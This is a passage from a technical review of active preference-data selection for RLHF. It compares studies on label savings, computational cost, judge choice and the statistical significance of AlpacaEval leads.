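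A finite pool also limits the saving in labels an experiment can measure. If a rule needs 5,000 labels to match a model trained on the whole pool of 20,000, the measured saving is at most fourfold. The two arms must also converge as their budgets approach the size of the pool. Asking about the same pair twice adds no information if the dataset holds one label for it, whereas real raters might give different answers.

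### Two studies of human judgements on summaries

Gleave and Irving used human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected in 2020 for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The training set contained 92,858 comparisons between automatically written summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. To build an ensemble of reward models with 417 million parameters each, Gleave and Irving copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned all of its weights on a different random half of the data.

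For each label, they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that a rule ranked as most informative. They tried three rules. Uncertainty sampling picks the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. Their version of Thompson sampling picks the comparison to which one randomly drawn member assigns the highest reward. The third, a variance rule, works like infomax. After 4,096 labels and five seeds, none was significantly more accurate than random selection. The same was true at 1,024 labels, and on a separate test set of news summaries.

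A selection rule had little room to show an advantage, because even when trained on the full dataset, the same reward model agreed with human verdicts only about 62% of the time, 12 points above chance. With a range that narrow, a comparison over five seeds could easily fail to detect a modest saving in labels.

Gleave and Irving also tested whether an ensemble's members disagreed more on pairs where its error was larger. They trained an "oracle" on all the human data and used it to supply the labels, so the true probability of each label was known exactly. They then trained an ensemble on part of this data and compared its disagreement on each pair with its actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error ranks. They suspect that the members were too alike, because all of them started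 from one pretrained model and fine-tuning changed them only slightly.

Melo and colleagues agree that uncertainty estimates for language models are biased, and add a second problem. They measure the uncertainty of a pair by the information its label should provide about the model's parameters. For $K$ ensemble members with predicted probabilities $p_k$, this is

$$U = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)$$

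where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a verdict with probability $p$. If two members both say 50%, each entropy is 1 bit and $U$ is zero. If one says 10% and the other 90%, the average is still 50%, but each member is fairly sure of itself and $U$ is 0.53 bits.

This score suits a learner that updates its model after every label. But human raters work in batches, and a comparison's score doesn't depend on what else is in the batch. Suppose a pool contains ten comparisons of summaries of one post, and the ensemble is split on whether the summaries should mention a particular detail. All ten get a high score and go into the batch, although the first label or two might have resolved the disagreement.

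To prevent this, Melo and colleagues add a second term that rewards variety among the prompts:

$$\text{score}(x,y_1,y_2) = U(x,y_1,y_2) + \lambda\,\hat{H}\big(X_{\text{chosen}} \cup \{x\}\big)$$

Here $\hat{H}$ estimates how spread out the chosen prompts would be if $x$ were added, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that spread. The estimate uses the distances between the language model's embeddings of the prompts, so it requires no labels. The method picks the comparison with the highest score, lowers the scores of others with similar prompts, and repeats until the batch is full. It then obtains the labels for the whole batch and retrains the ensemble.

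| | Gleave and Irving | Melo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Reddit summaries | Reddit and news summaries |
| Ensemble | Fully fine-tuned copies of a language model | Small networks on one frozen language model |
| Basis for selection | Distance from 50%, one member's reward, or disagreement | Disagreement plus variety of prompts |
| Candidates for each label | 16 drawn at random | The whole remaining pool |
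| Yardstick | Accuracy | Log-likelihood |
| Result | No significant gain | 33% fewer labels (Reddit), 68% fewer (news) |

A 33% reduction in labels is a label-efficiency gain of about 1.5 times, and a 68% reduction is a gain of about 3.1 times. Both figures are for the preference model, since the study was about predicting human choices, not training a policy with the result.

Poor uncertainty estimates are a better explanation for Gleave and Irving's failure than redundant batches, and their own correlations support it. Redundancy was probably not the cause, because each comparison they labeled was the best of a fresh random draw of 16, so a cluster of near-identical comparisons could not fill a batch. Redundancy is a greater danger for a rule that searches the whole pool, like the one Melo and colleagues use.

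The new ensemble does not obviously solve the problem that Gleave and Irving diagnosed, because its members share an entire frozen language model and so have even more in common than fine-tuned copies do. The variety term may matter more, because it depends on the embeddings and remains useful when the ensemble's disagreement is misleading. The choice of metric could also explain part of the gap. If a model raises its probability for the winning response from 55% to 70%, its log-likelihood improves but its accuracy does not change.

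Redundancy also helps to explain why infomax could work on Gemma without a variety term. Each batch in that experiment contained one pair from each of 64 prompts, and infomax did not choose the prompts. So it could not fill a batch with pairs on one topic, however uncertain the ensemble was about that topic.

### Reward accuracy and win rates in later studies

Four later studies compare active selection with random selection on stored comparisons. Two of them, *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) and *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023), went on to train a policy. The other two, a study by Zhao and Jun and *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025), stopped at the reward model.

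| Study | Comparisons | Outcome measured | Selection against random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Film reviews, labels from a classifier | Reward accuracy, win rate | More accurate with an eighth of the labels; won 60:40 with a quarter |
| Das and colleagues | Anthropic HH-RLHF, reweighted | Reward accuracy, win rate | More accurate; won 60:40 |
| Mehta and colleagues | HH-RLHF and Reddit comments | Win rate | Ahead late in training, with much noise |
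| Li and colleagues | UltraFeedback | Reward accuracy | 0.3 to 1.5 points higher |
| Zhao and Jun | HH-RLHF | Reward accuracy, best of 8 responses | Higher on both |

This distinction matters because reward accuracy and policy quality can diverge, as they did for infomax in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments. Zhao and Jun list how reward-model accuracy affects the final language model as an open question.

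Das and colleagues measure uncertainty without an ensemble. They represent each response by a fixed list of features from the language model and take the difference $z$ between the two lists. The rule picks pairs with a high value of

$$b(z) = \sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{s} z_s z_s^\top$$

where the sum runs over the pairs labelled so far and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The score is high if few labelled pairs differ in the same way. Suppose there are two features, length and politeness, $\lambda$ is 1, and 99 labelled pairs each differ by one unit in length only. A further pair that differs by one unit in length scores 0.1, while a pair that differs by one unit in politeness scores 1. In this version of the method, the raters' verdicts do not affect the score at all, so it measures how well the data cover the features and ignores what the model has learned from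 the answers.

On film reviews, a reward model trained on 250 pairs chosen in this way (5% of a 5,000-pair pool) was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 pairs chosen at random (40%). This is the largest reduction in labels in the table. However, the labels came from a sentiment classifier, and "more positive" is a far simpler standard than human preference, so a few well-spread examples may be enough to learn it.

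In their second experiment, Das and colleagues scored every pair in Anthropic's dialogue data with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. They then raised the share of near-ties, pairs whose scores differed by less than a point, from about 43% of the pairs they had sorted to 56% of the final pool. They acknowledge that random selection is more likely to do badly on such a pool. The 60:40 win rate therefore shows what selection can gain when many pairs are uninformative, and probably overstates the gain on an ordinary pool. The reward model used for sorting was also the judge.

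They also offer a theoretical argument against random selection. In their example, all but one of $N$ prompts teach the same lesson, and the remaining prompt needs a different one. A random sample much smaller than $N$ will probably miss that prompt, and the learner then gets it wrong. With 1,000 prompts, the loss is about 6.9 reward points on the missed prompt but only 0.007 points averaged over all the prompts, because the learner answers the other 999 correctly. The argument matters for developers who worry about rare, dangerous requests, but it does not predict a visible difference in an average win rate.

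Li and colleagues claim performance comparable to passive learning with only 21% of the labels. That figure appears to come from dividing their 6,400 selected labels by the 30,000 random ones in their passive experiment. They also tested random selection with 6,400 labels, which is a much more useful comparison. The table shows reward-model accuracy (%) over five runs for two ways of fitting the reward model.

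| Fitting method | Random, 6,400 labels | Selected, 6,400 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum likelihood | 69.51 ± 0.5 | 69.82 ± 0.4 |
| Their one-pass update | 68.97 ± 0.6 | 70.43 ± 0.3 |

On the same small budget, random selection came within 1.5 points of the best result. With standard fitting, it came within 0.3 points of a similar selection rule, which is less than the variation between runs. Most of the apparent fivefold saving therefore arises because accuracy improves little beyond the first few thousand labels, whichever pairs a developer picks. The study is also weak evidence about human preferences. Li and colleagues describe UltraFeedback's labels as human, but researchers generally understand them to be GPT-4's.

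Mehta and colleagues come closest to testing how selecting human-labeled comparisons affects the trained policy. They trained Llama-7B with DPO on up to 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data and from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset of Reddit comments. They selected the prompts for which the best reward the policy might achieve was most uncertain. To estimate this uncertainty, they used dropout, running the policy several times with different parts of a layer switched off at random. GPT-3.5 then compared the policy's answers with the responses that people had preferred.

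The rule had the highest win rate towards the end of training, ahead of random selection and a rule that picks the prompts with the most variable predictions. The researchers call the results noisy and could run only a few seeds. They claim an improvement of more than 13% for the paper as a whole, and its main experiments generated new responses and used labels from GPT-4o-mini. Those experiments used a different selection rule, which cannot be tested on recorded data because it assumes that the starting policy has not seen the candidate responses. The researchers had already fine-tuned that policy to imitate the preferred ones.

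Zhao and Jun trained only a linear output layer on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They argue that wide uncertainty about a pair is harmless if its winner is already clear. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

$$D(z) - |\hat{\Delta}(z)|$$

where $\hat{\Delta}$ is the estimated difference in reward and $D$ is the margin of error around it. If one pair has an estimated difference of 2 ± 1.5 and another 0.1 ± 0.4 (invented numbers), the first scores −0.5 and the second 0.3, so the rule asks about the second. Infomax would probably ask about the first, whose winning probability ranges from 62% to 97%, compared with 43% to 62% for the second.

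With batches of 50 labels, the rule gave more accurate reward models than random selection and four other methods. The researchers also had each reward model pick the best of eight responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models judged the picks, and on average both rated the new rule's picks above those of every alternative at all three label budgets, though some confidence intervals included zero. Of the four studies, this one gives the best evidence that selection improves a reward model trained on human labels, because its control is fair and it has many runs. It did not test how well a policy performs after training on that reward model.

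### Do people disagree about the pairs that rules select?

Melo and colleagues cite agreement rates of 60% to 75% between human labellers on data of this kind. If all pairs were equally contentious, a single label would match the majority view 72% to 85% of the time. Real pairs vary in how contentious they are, and a selection rule could choose the pairs people disagree on most.

Gleave and Irving attribute the failure of uncertainty sampling to randomness in human verdicts, which varied greatly between pairs in their data and was often large enough to mask epistemic uncertainty. They used an ensemble to separate the two, but its estimates were too poor.

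Das and colleagues likewise treated near-ties as a problem for random selection. Zhao and Jun instead seek them out, as does *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024), which, according to Melo and colleagues, selects responses with the smallest estimated gap in reward. These views conflict less than they seem to. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one label carries about the size of a reward gap is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the better response wins. This is 0.25 for an exact tie and 0.105 for a gap of two points, so a label on a near-tie carries more than twice as much information about the size of the gap as a label on a two-point gap.

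Finding out which response is better takes far more labels when the two are nearly tied. To estimate a gap of two points with a standard error of one point, a developer needs about 10 labels. For a gap of 0.1 points and a standard error of 0.05, the number is about 1,600, and picking the wrong response loses only 0.1 points of reward. A few labels on near-ties can teach a reward model that the responses are about equally good, but a rule that keeps selecting them until it finds a winner will waste most of its labeling budget.

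All of this assumes that people disagree in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes. They may have different tastes, in which case a single reward cannot represent them, or they may be tired or careless. Gleave and Irving recount one case of careless labelling, in which Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and their model learned mainly to copy the opening sentences of an article. Ziegler and colleagues attributed this to labellers who were short of time and chose copied text because it was quick to check. More labels of the same quality would have reinforced the copying. Even a modest reduction in the number of labels could help if developers used the savings to give each labeller more time.

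The evidence on whether noise cancels the benefit of selection is indirect and mixed. On Reddit summaries, picking pairs with a predicted preference near 50% did no better than picking at random. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Zhao and Jun found that the same rule started slowly but eventually came close to their own method, so human labels on apparently close pairs must have been of some use. Neither result shows whether raters disagree more on selected pairs than on random ones. Testing that would require several people to label each pair of both kinds.

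The altered pool of Das and colleagues shows how easily an experiment can hide the problem. They grouped pairs by the reward model's score for the response people had preferred minus its score for the rejected one, using ranges of −1 to 1, 1 to 3, and above 3. Pairs in which the rejected response scored more than 1 point higher fell outside these groups and apparently dropped out. The reward model would have been wrong about some of them, but others were probably the mislabelled or disputed pairs that a live project would have to pay for.

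None of these studies had people label new pairs chosen by its selection rule. The experiments with newly generated responses, from Gemini Nano to Gemma and Llama, used other models to label them. A reduction in labels measured in either setting may not hold when people judge responses from a changing policy. Raters might take longer over closely matched answers or guess more often, so a rule that needs fewer labels could still take more working hours than its label count suggests.

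## What exploration costs in computation

Exploration methods save raters' time but use more computation, because they generate extra responses, score them and often train an ensemble to pick one pair for labelling. Even a small reduction in labels covers the cost of this computation when people supply them at about a dollar each, but the computation can cost more than the labels it saves when an AI system supplies them for a fraction of a cent.

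### Responses and scores per label

Generating responses tends to take the most computation. A language model writes a response one token at a time, whereas a reward model can score a finished response in a single pass. Liu and colleagues describe response sampling and preference labelling as the bottleneck of online training.

| Method | Responses generated per label | Work needed to choose the pair |
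|---|---|---|
| Plain passive collection | 2 | None |
| Best and worst of eight | 8 | One reward model scores all eight |
| Double Thompson sampling or infomax on Gemini Nano | 100 | Ten small networks score each response |
| SEA | 20 per prompt, about 29 per real label | 20 small networks on a 0.4-billion-parameter model |
| Infomax on Gemma | 32, including 16 candidates for labelling | 100 pairs of small networks on a 9-billion-parameter reward model |
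| APL, two-stage version | Over 500 | Entropy of each prompt, then margin of each remaining pair |
| SELM | 1 | None |
| XPO | 2 | None |

SEA's count rises to 29 because it generates 20 responses to every prompt but, after a short initial phase, sends only 70% of prompts to the labeller. The APL figure comes from Muldrew and colleagues' summarisation experiment, where the entropy step needed eight samples for each of 8,192 prompts to choose 128 pairs. Their margin-only version skips that step.

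These per-label counts overstate the total cost of a method that needs fewer labels. In the experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues, double Thompson sampling matched passive collection with about 3,000 labels instead of 30,000, but generated about 300,000 responses instead of 60,000. Each label saved required about nine extra responses from a very small model. If SEA needs a fifth to a half as many labels as passive collection, it generates roughly three to seven times as many responses in total.

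On Gemma, the exploring arm in Asghari and colleagues' experiment used fewer labels than the offline arm and may also have generated fewer responses. It generated 16 responses to each labelled prompt and 16 to an unlabelled one, or about 640,000 by the time it had 20,000 labels. The offline arm generated two responses for each label and two more when it trained the policy, or about 800,000 for 200,000 labels. The exploring arm also trained the policy on fewer pairs, about 80,000 compared with 200,000. These totals suggest that the tenfold reduction in labels did not require much more computation, though they exclude scoring responses and training the ensemble, and the researchers give no timings.

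Passive collection can also require a lot of computation. The periodic arm on Gemma retrained both the reward model and the policy from their starting weights after every 25,600 labels, using all the labels collected so far. By 200,000 labels, this adds up to about 4.6 times as much training as a single pass. Asghari and colleagues note that shorter intervals improve performance but require onerous computation, which is one reason they developed continuous updates.

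Optimism terms add almost no computation. Xie and colleagues call XPO a one-line change to online DPO. Its extra term uses the log-probability of one of the two responses in each pair, which online DPO already computes for its loss. Zhang and colleagues also claim that SELM adds almost no computation. Its term uses the log-probability of the newly generated response, which requires an extra calculation only when that response ranks second of three and is therefore left out of the training pair.

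### The twentyfold measurement

Oh and colleagues timed their APL-style rule and random selection on an Nvidia H200 GPU. One cycle of selection and training took 180.93 seconds with the APL-style rule, 20.2 times the 8.95 seconds it took with random selection.

A cycle consists of acquiring data (generating candidates, scoring them and selecting pairs) and then updating the policy on the newly labelled batch. This definition does not explicitly include the time the judge takes to label the pairs.

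It is unclear whether one cycle produces one label or 64. The researchers give the times in seconds per query, which suggests one, but they also refer to a newly queried batch, and their batches contained 64 pairs. The size of the experiment makes 64 more likely. With one label per cycle, an APL run of 10,000 labels would take about 21 days on one GPU, and all 81 APL runs (27 combinations with three seeds each) would take more than four and a half GPU-years. With 64, a run would take about eight hours, and all 81 would take less than a month of GPU time.

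The comparison of computation may also use a different random baseline from the comparison of quality. Oh and colleagues say they matched the amount of generation between the two arms, but they list generating a candidate pool as part of APL's extra computation. It would not be extra if random selection generated the same pool, so the timing seems to compare APL with a random method that generates only what it needs. That comparison is more useful to a developer, since random selection doesn't need a large pool.

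The ratio depends heavily on the implementation. In the timing results, the researchers do not separate generation, scoring and updates, or state which policy they timed. The hyperparameter tables also omit the number of candidates per prompt, although doubling it would roughly double the computation needed for generation.

Software also affects computing time. Liu and colleagues compared their training system with Hugging Face's implementation of online DPO on the same eight GPUs. Hugging Face's took up to 2.5 times as long per batch, partly because Liu and colleagues used a specialised engine for generating text. Faster generation would help APL more than random selection. If each cycle in the test by Oh and colleagues included 4.95 seconds of policy updates and spent the rest on generation and scoring, making generation and scoring five times faster would lower the ratio from 20 to 7.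 The twentyfold figure therefore measures one implementation of one rule, and is weak evidence of how much computation SEA or infomax on Gemma needs.

### When fewer labels cost less

Suppose passive collection needs $N$ labels to reach some win rate, and an exploring method needs $N/g$, where $g$ is the label-efficiency gain. Each label has a price $p$ and a computing cost, $c_{\text{passive}}$ or $c_{\text{active}}$. Exploration is cheaper if

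$$\frac{N}{g}\,(p + c_{\text{active}}) < N\,(p + c_{\text{passive}}) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad g > \frac{p + c_{\text{active}}}{p + c_{\text{passive}}}$$

If labels are very expensive, the threshold is close to 1, and almost any saving is worthwhile. If they are free, the threshold is the ratio of the computing costs.

At an illustrative GPU price of $3 an hour, Oh and colleagues' timings give a cost of about 15 cents per cycle for APL and 0.75 cents for random selection. A human label might cost $1, for five minutes' work at $12 an hour, and an AI label might cost 0.1 cents. The table shows the smallest label-efficiency gain at which exploration breaks even.

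| Price of a label | One label per cycle | 64 labels per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1.14 | 1.002 |
| 10 cents | 2.3 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 cents | 18 | 3.0 |
| Free | 20.2 | 20.2 |

If human labels cost $1 each, APL would break even with about 12% fewer labels, even if each cycle yielded only one. If AI labels cost a tenth of a cent each, it would need about 94% fewer labels to break even at one label per cycle, or two-thirds fewer at 64 labels per cycle.

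Oh and colleagues conclude that APL's overhead is hard to justify. For human labels, the more serious problem is that APL usually did worse than random selection in their stable runs. A method that needs more labels and more computation than random selection costs more overall, whatever the price of a label. If APL had needed a quarter fewer labels than random selection, its twentyfold computational overhead would have been worthwhile at $1 per label.

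The rule also implies that testing exploration with AI labels and then describing the result as a saving can be misleading. Most of these experiments used AI labels in place of human ones, which is a reasonable way to estimate $g$. But a developer who will keep using AI labels could often do better by collecting more of them at random. AI labels also require computation. Liu and colleagues trained and generated on a single machine with eight GPUs, and ran the labelling model for all their concurrent experiments on a separate server with 16 more. A larger judge raises $p$ and makes exploration more worthwhile.

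Both $g$ and the computing costs must come from the same pair of methods. The tenfold saving on Gemma was relative to offline training, so combining it with the computing cost of the passive online arm would overstate the benefit of exploration. The break-even rule also assumes a constant computing cost per label, but a method that retrains on all its labels after each batch becomes more expensive per label as the collection grows.

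### Giving the passive method the same computation

Comparing methods at equal numbers of labels can still favour the one that uses more computation. The passive method might have performed as well if it had used the same computation to generate more candidates, train for longer or search for better settings.

Generating more candidates does not by itself help passive collection, because a random pair from 100 responses is no more informative than two fresh samples from the same model. The extra responses are useful only if a reward model filters them or labels them for training. The difference in generation on Gemini Nano, 100 responses compared with two, therefore did not in itself make the comparison unfair. It also does not explain the whole lead of double Thompson sampling, since the Boltzmann arm also had 100 responses to choose from and did worse.

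SEA is more open to the objection, because its policy trains on extra pairs that the ensemble labels. After each step, the ensemble also trains on five batches drawn from the labels collected so far. The passive baseline has no reward model to train. Liu and colleagues added a reward model to another passive version, but used it only to pick the best of several answers at test time. Part of SEA's advantage may therefore come from getting more training out of each label.

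Dwaracherla and colleagues trained the reward model for 1, 10 or 100 steps after each round of labels. Infomax improved with more steps, but the other methods, including the passive one, began to overfit, so extra training computation stopped helping them beyond a point. These results come from small networks on top of a fixed model, and a policy with billions of parameters might behave differently.

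The studies vary in what they kept equal.

| Comparison | Responses generated | Policy updates | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling and passive, Gemini Nano | 100 and 2 per label | None (fixed policy) | Similar searches, plus one extra setting for ensembles |
| Infomax and random pairs, Gemma | Equal | Equal | Trial and error in both arms |
| SEA and passive online DPO | 20 and 2 per prompt | About 1.4 times as many per real label for SEA | Extra search for SEA's ensemble penalty |
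| APL and random selection, 2026 | Reportedly equal | Equal | Same settings for both |
| SELM and iterative DPO | Equal | Equal | Grid search for the baseline, then four values of $\alpha$ for SELM |
| XPO and iterative DPO | Equal | Equal | Extra schedule for XPO's optimism term |

The SELM and XPO experiments come closest to using equal computation with and without exploration, and their gains were small. Larger gains elsewhere may therefore come from extra computation, although the methods also differ. Two results count against that explanation. Infomax beat random selection on Gemma when both arms generated the same number of responses and made the same policy updates. Its only extra computation was a scoring pass to choose pairs and the training of its small networks. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, small-margin pairs also beat random pairs from the same pool of responses.

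Neither experiment gave the passive arm the exploring arm's full computing budget to use freely. On Gemma, the difference in computation was probably small, so it is unlikely to explain much of the gap between the two curves. It was much larger on Gemini Nano and in the SEA experiments, where a passive method that used a reward model to filter its responses or label extra pairs might have recovered some of the gain.

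Tuning is harder to equalise because it uses labels as well as computation. The offline arm on Gemma, for example, saved a checkpoint every 160 batches and kept the one with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts. This took about 20,000 simulator comparisons, which don't count towards the arm's 200,000 labels. A developer relying on human raters would have to pay for these comparisons or use a cheaper judge.

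Exploration adds settings to tune, such as the size of the ensemble and how strongly to keep its members apart. Suppose passive collection needs 10,000 labels at $1 each, and exploration has a label-efficiency gain of 1.5. Under the more expensive interpretation of the APL timings, the passive run costs about $10,100 and the exploring run about $7,700, a saving of $2,400. If the developer has to repeat the exploring run once with different settings and fresh labels, exploration costs about $15,300 in total, more than passive collection. Tuning on simulated labels first would avoid most of the expense of repeating the run, provided the best settings also work best with human raters.

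## Whether gains survive a change of judge, benchmark or model size

Simulated labels are a good guide for developers only if the methods that do best with them also do best with labels from people. Almost every experiment on newly generated responses used labels from models, so those experiments cannot test this directly, but they can show whether a gain measured with one judge, benchmark or model size also appears with another. So far, that depends on the method. The gain from SEA, Liu and colleagues' Thompson sampling method, held up with a new judge on AlpacaEval but not on Arena-Hard. The leads of SELM and XPO are about as large as AlpacaEval's sampling error. All the evidence comes from policies with about nine billion parameters or fewer.

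### Who labelled the pairs and who scored the result

The last column of the table gives each gain in the units the researchers used, so multiples and percentage points are not comparable.

| Method | Source of training labels | Source of scores | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling, Gemini Nano | Simulator built on Gemini Pro | Same simulator | Tenfold over passive |
| Infomax, Gemma | Simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Same simulator | Tenfold over offline |
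| SEA | Skywork reward model | Same reward model | Two- to fivefold over passive |
| APL, 2024 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 1 to 6 points over random |
| APL-style rule, 2026 | Six judges in turn | Same judge each time | None consistent |
| GEB | URM reward model | Apparently the same model | 1.2 to 2.6 points over iterative DPO |
| GEB, Llama-3 only | URM reward model | GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 | −0.8 to 2.6 points over iterative DPO |
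| SELM | PairRM | GPT-4-based judge on AlpacaEval 2 | 2.1 and 1.5 points over iterative DPO |
| XPO | A preference model | Judges of AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard | 2.0 and 2.3 points over iterative DPO |
| AERO | A reward model | Judge of AlpacaEval 2 | 2.4 to 3.9 points over passive, with under half the labels |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | Qwen 3 235B | Four benchmarks | 8.1 points over random |

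The three largest multiples come from experiments in which the same model labelled the training preferences and judged the results. Sharing a judge may inflate the benefit of exploration, but the difference could also come from the method, since those experiments used ensembles of reward models while SELM and XPO used optimism terms.

Oh and colleagues provide a partial test. According to their description of the experiments, the same model labelled the pairs and scored the trained policy, though another passage in the paper mentions a separate judge for evaluation. Random selection still won more often than APL, so using the same judge for both does not guarantee that active selection will do better.

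With DeBERTa, the weakest judge, random selection had an average win rate of 84.5% and APL 80.1% over the nine combinations of dataset and policy. APL should have done especially well there if active selection found a judge's errors faster. But APL selects pairs on which the policy makes confident predictions, rather than pairs unfamiliar to an ensemble, so a shared judge could still favour infomax or Thompson sampling.

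Gains can also appear without a shared judge. AERO led on AlpacaEval with all three policies, and double reversed Thompson sampling had one of the largest leads in points, though much of that lead may come from the contrast between the responses in each pair. A shared judge is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain, but these experiments do not show how much it adds.

### How exploration could find a judge's errors

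Reward over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the score a judge gives a policy's responses after those responses have stopped getting better for people. The Gemma policy that learned to give empty responses is an extreme case.

Exploration can help to correct a learned reward model's errors, but it can also reinforce errors that the model shares with the labeller. If the reward model overrates an unusual type of response, an exploring method is likely to send such a response for labelling. The label will help to correct the error if the labeller rates the response accurately, but will reinforce it if the labeller overrates the response too.

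Exploration could make this happen sooner. Suppose one response in a thousand flatters the user, and the labeller always rewards flattery although people dislike it. Two ordinary samples include a flattering response about once in 500 prompts, a pool of 16 about once in 63, and a pool of 100 about once in 11. Few earlier labels cover such responses, so the ensemble will probably disagree about them and infomax will often select them. With 16 candidates, the reward model could learn to reward flattery from about an eighth as many labels as with two samples. It could learn just as quickly about a rare response that people do like, because the selection rule doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

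Ordinary disagreement between the judge and people would not change the label-efficiency gain. Suppose a person would reverse the simulator's verdict on a quarter of prompts, whichever policy wrote the response. That is close to how often the simulator of Dwaracherla and colleagues failed to match human choices. A simulator win rate of $w$ then corresponds to a human win rate of

$$0.75w + 0.25(1-w) = 0.25 + 0.5w$$

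A four-point lead in win rate under the simulator shrinks to two points with human judges. But policies with equal win rates under the simulator also have equal win rates with human judges, so the ratio between the numbers of labels that active and passive collection need to reach the same win rate doesn't change.

The judge's errors inflate the apparent saving in labels if exploration benefits from them more than passive collection does. If passive collection's score rises by one point with each doubling of labels, each point of exploration's lead that comes from these errors doubles the apparent saving, so removing one such point would turn a tenfold saving into a fivefold one.

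Asghari and colleagues argue that their results are more likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than the Gemma policy and makes more complex choices. This reasonably answers the concern that a simple simulator would be too easy to learn from, but it does not address errors that the simulator makes both when it labels pairs and when it scores the policy. Both DeepMind teams could test the tenfold figures by scoring their trained systems with an unrelated judge, which would require no further training.

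### Experiments with more than one judge

SEA also did best when Liu and colleagues retrained their 1-billion-parameter policy with labels from GPT-4o-mini. They define the win rate by the labeller's verdicts, so GPT-4o-mini presumably scored these runs too. The experiment shows that SEA's lead does not depend on one particular labeller, but it does not test whether an independent judge would also prefer SEA's responses.

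The later runs by Singhal and colleagues provide evidence that gains can survive a change of judge. SEA scored higher than passive collection on AlpacaEval, whose judge supplied no training labels, but not on Arena-Hard. Yang and colleagues' ranking of selection rules also held under a second judge.

The GEB experiments were less consistent. In Li and colleagues' Llama-3 runs, the three versions ranked in the opposite order on AlpacaEval, as scored by GPT-4, from their order on held-out prompts.

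Oh and colleagues tested four judges on the same harmlessness prompts with the same three policies. Each judge labelled and scored its own runs. The table gives win rates averaged over the policies.

| Judge | Random | APL | APL's lead, points | Policies on which APL led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.5% | 96.9% | +13.4 | 2 of 3 |
| Beaver | 67.1% | 74.6% | +7.5 | 3 of 3 |
| Skywork | 70.5% | 69.0% | −1.6 | 1 of 3 |
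| GPT-5-mini | 79.7% | 70.0% | −9.7 | 0 of 3 |

APL appears to work when Beaver is the judge but appears harmful when GPT-5-mini is. APL's leads with DeBERTa and Beaver come mostly from random-selection runs that collapsed, and the GPT-5 runs also used a lower learning rate. The judges also apply different standards. Beaver scores safety, and an empty response is safe, while the instructions for GPT-5-mini also ask about helpfulness, accuracy, completeness and clarity, which an empty response lacks.

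A judge that scores higher on a standard test does not always produce more useful labels. Melikidze and colleagues chose Qwen 3 235B as their labeller even though a Skywork reward model scored higher on RewardBench 2. In early experiments, labels based on the Skywork scores had made the trained models significantly worse.

Changing the source of the human preferences can also reverse a gain. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained strong reward models on labels from weaker ones and tested them on other preference datasets. With the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, filtering the labels by confidence produced a large gain on comparisons from the same dataset but negative transfer to Anthropic's harmlessness data. The study did not test exploration, but it suggests that gains in replay experiments that train and test on a single dataset may not carry over to others.

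### How much a two-point lead on AlpacaEval means

AlpacaEval has 805 questions. If each is an independent win or loss and the true win rate is 25%, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{805}} \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 points. SELM's leads over iterative DPO were 2.06 points with Zephyr and 1.50 with Llama-3. A lead is the difference between two measured rates. If the two models' errors were unrelated, its standard error would be about 2.1 points for Zephyr and 2.4 for Llama-3, where the win rates are higher.

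Comparing the models question by question makes the error smaller. Both answer the same questions, and if a question is so hard that both lose to the reference model, it adds nothing to the difference between them. Let $d$ be the share of questions on which one model beats the reference and the other loses to it, and let $g$ be the lead. The standard error of the lead is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-g^2}{805}}$$

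Zhang and colleagues do not report $d$, so the table shows several possible values. The last two columns show each lead divided by its standard error, and researchers usually look for a ratio of about 2.

| Questions with different outcomes, $d$ | Standard error, points | Zephyr lead | Llama-3 lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Unrelated outcomes (36% and 45%) | 2.1 and 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

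The ratio would reach 2 only if the outcomes differed on fewer than about 9% of questions for Zephyr and 5% for Llama-3. That seems unlikely for separately trained models whose answers vary in wording and content. The calculation is approximate because graded preferences have less error than simple wins and losses, and AlpacaEval's length correction adds some uncertainty.

Variation between training runs adds further error. In Oh and colleagues' runs with GPT-5 judges, the median standard deviation between seeds was about 1.5 points. If SELM and iterative DPO varied as much, the difference between one run of each would have a standard error of 2.1 points from training alone. Combined with the 1.6 points from the choice of questions, the total standard error would be 2.6 points.

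According to the caption of SELM's results table, the scores are averages over three runs, but the text mentions averaging only for MT-Bench. If each method's score averages three separately trained models, the total standard error would fall to about 2.0 points, and even the larger of SELM's leads would be only about one standard error. More runs would not remove the error that comes from the limited set of questions, since every run uses the same 805. If outcomes differ on 20% of questions, reducing this error to one point would take about 2,000 questions.

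SELM leads on both models, so it may have an effect, but AlpacaEval is too small to confirm one of this size. It is also too small to confirm XPO's two-point lead. AERO's leads are somewhat more convincing because they are larger and appear with three policies, but they come from single runs.

### Length bias and automatic judges

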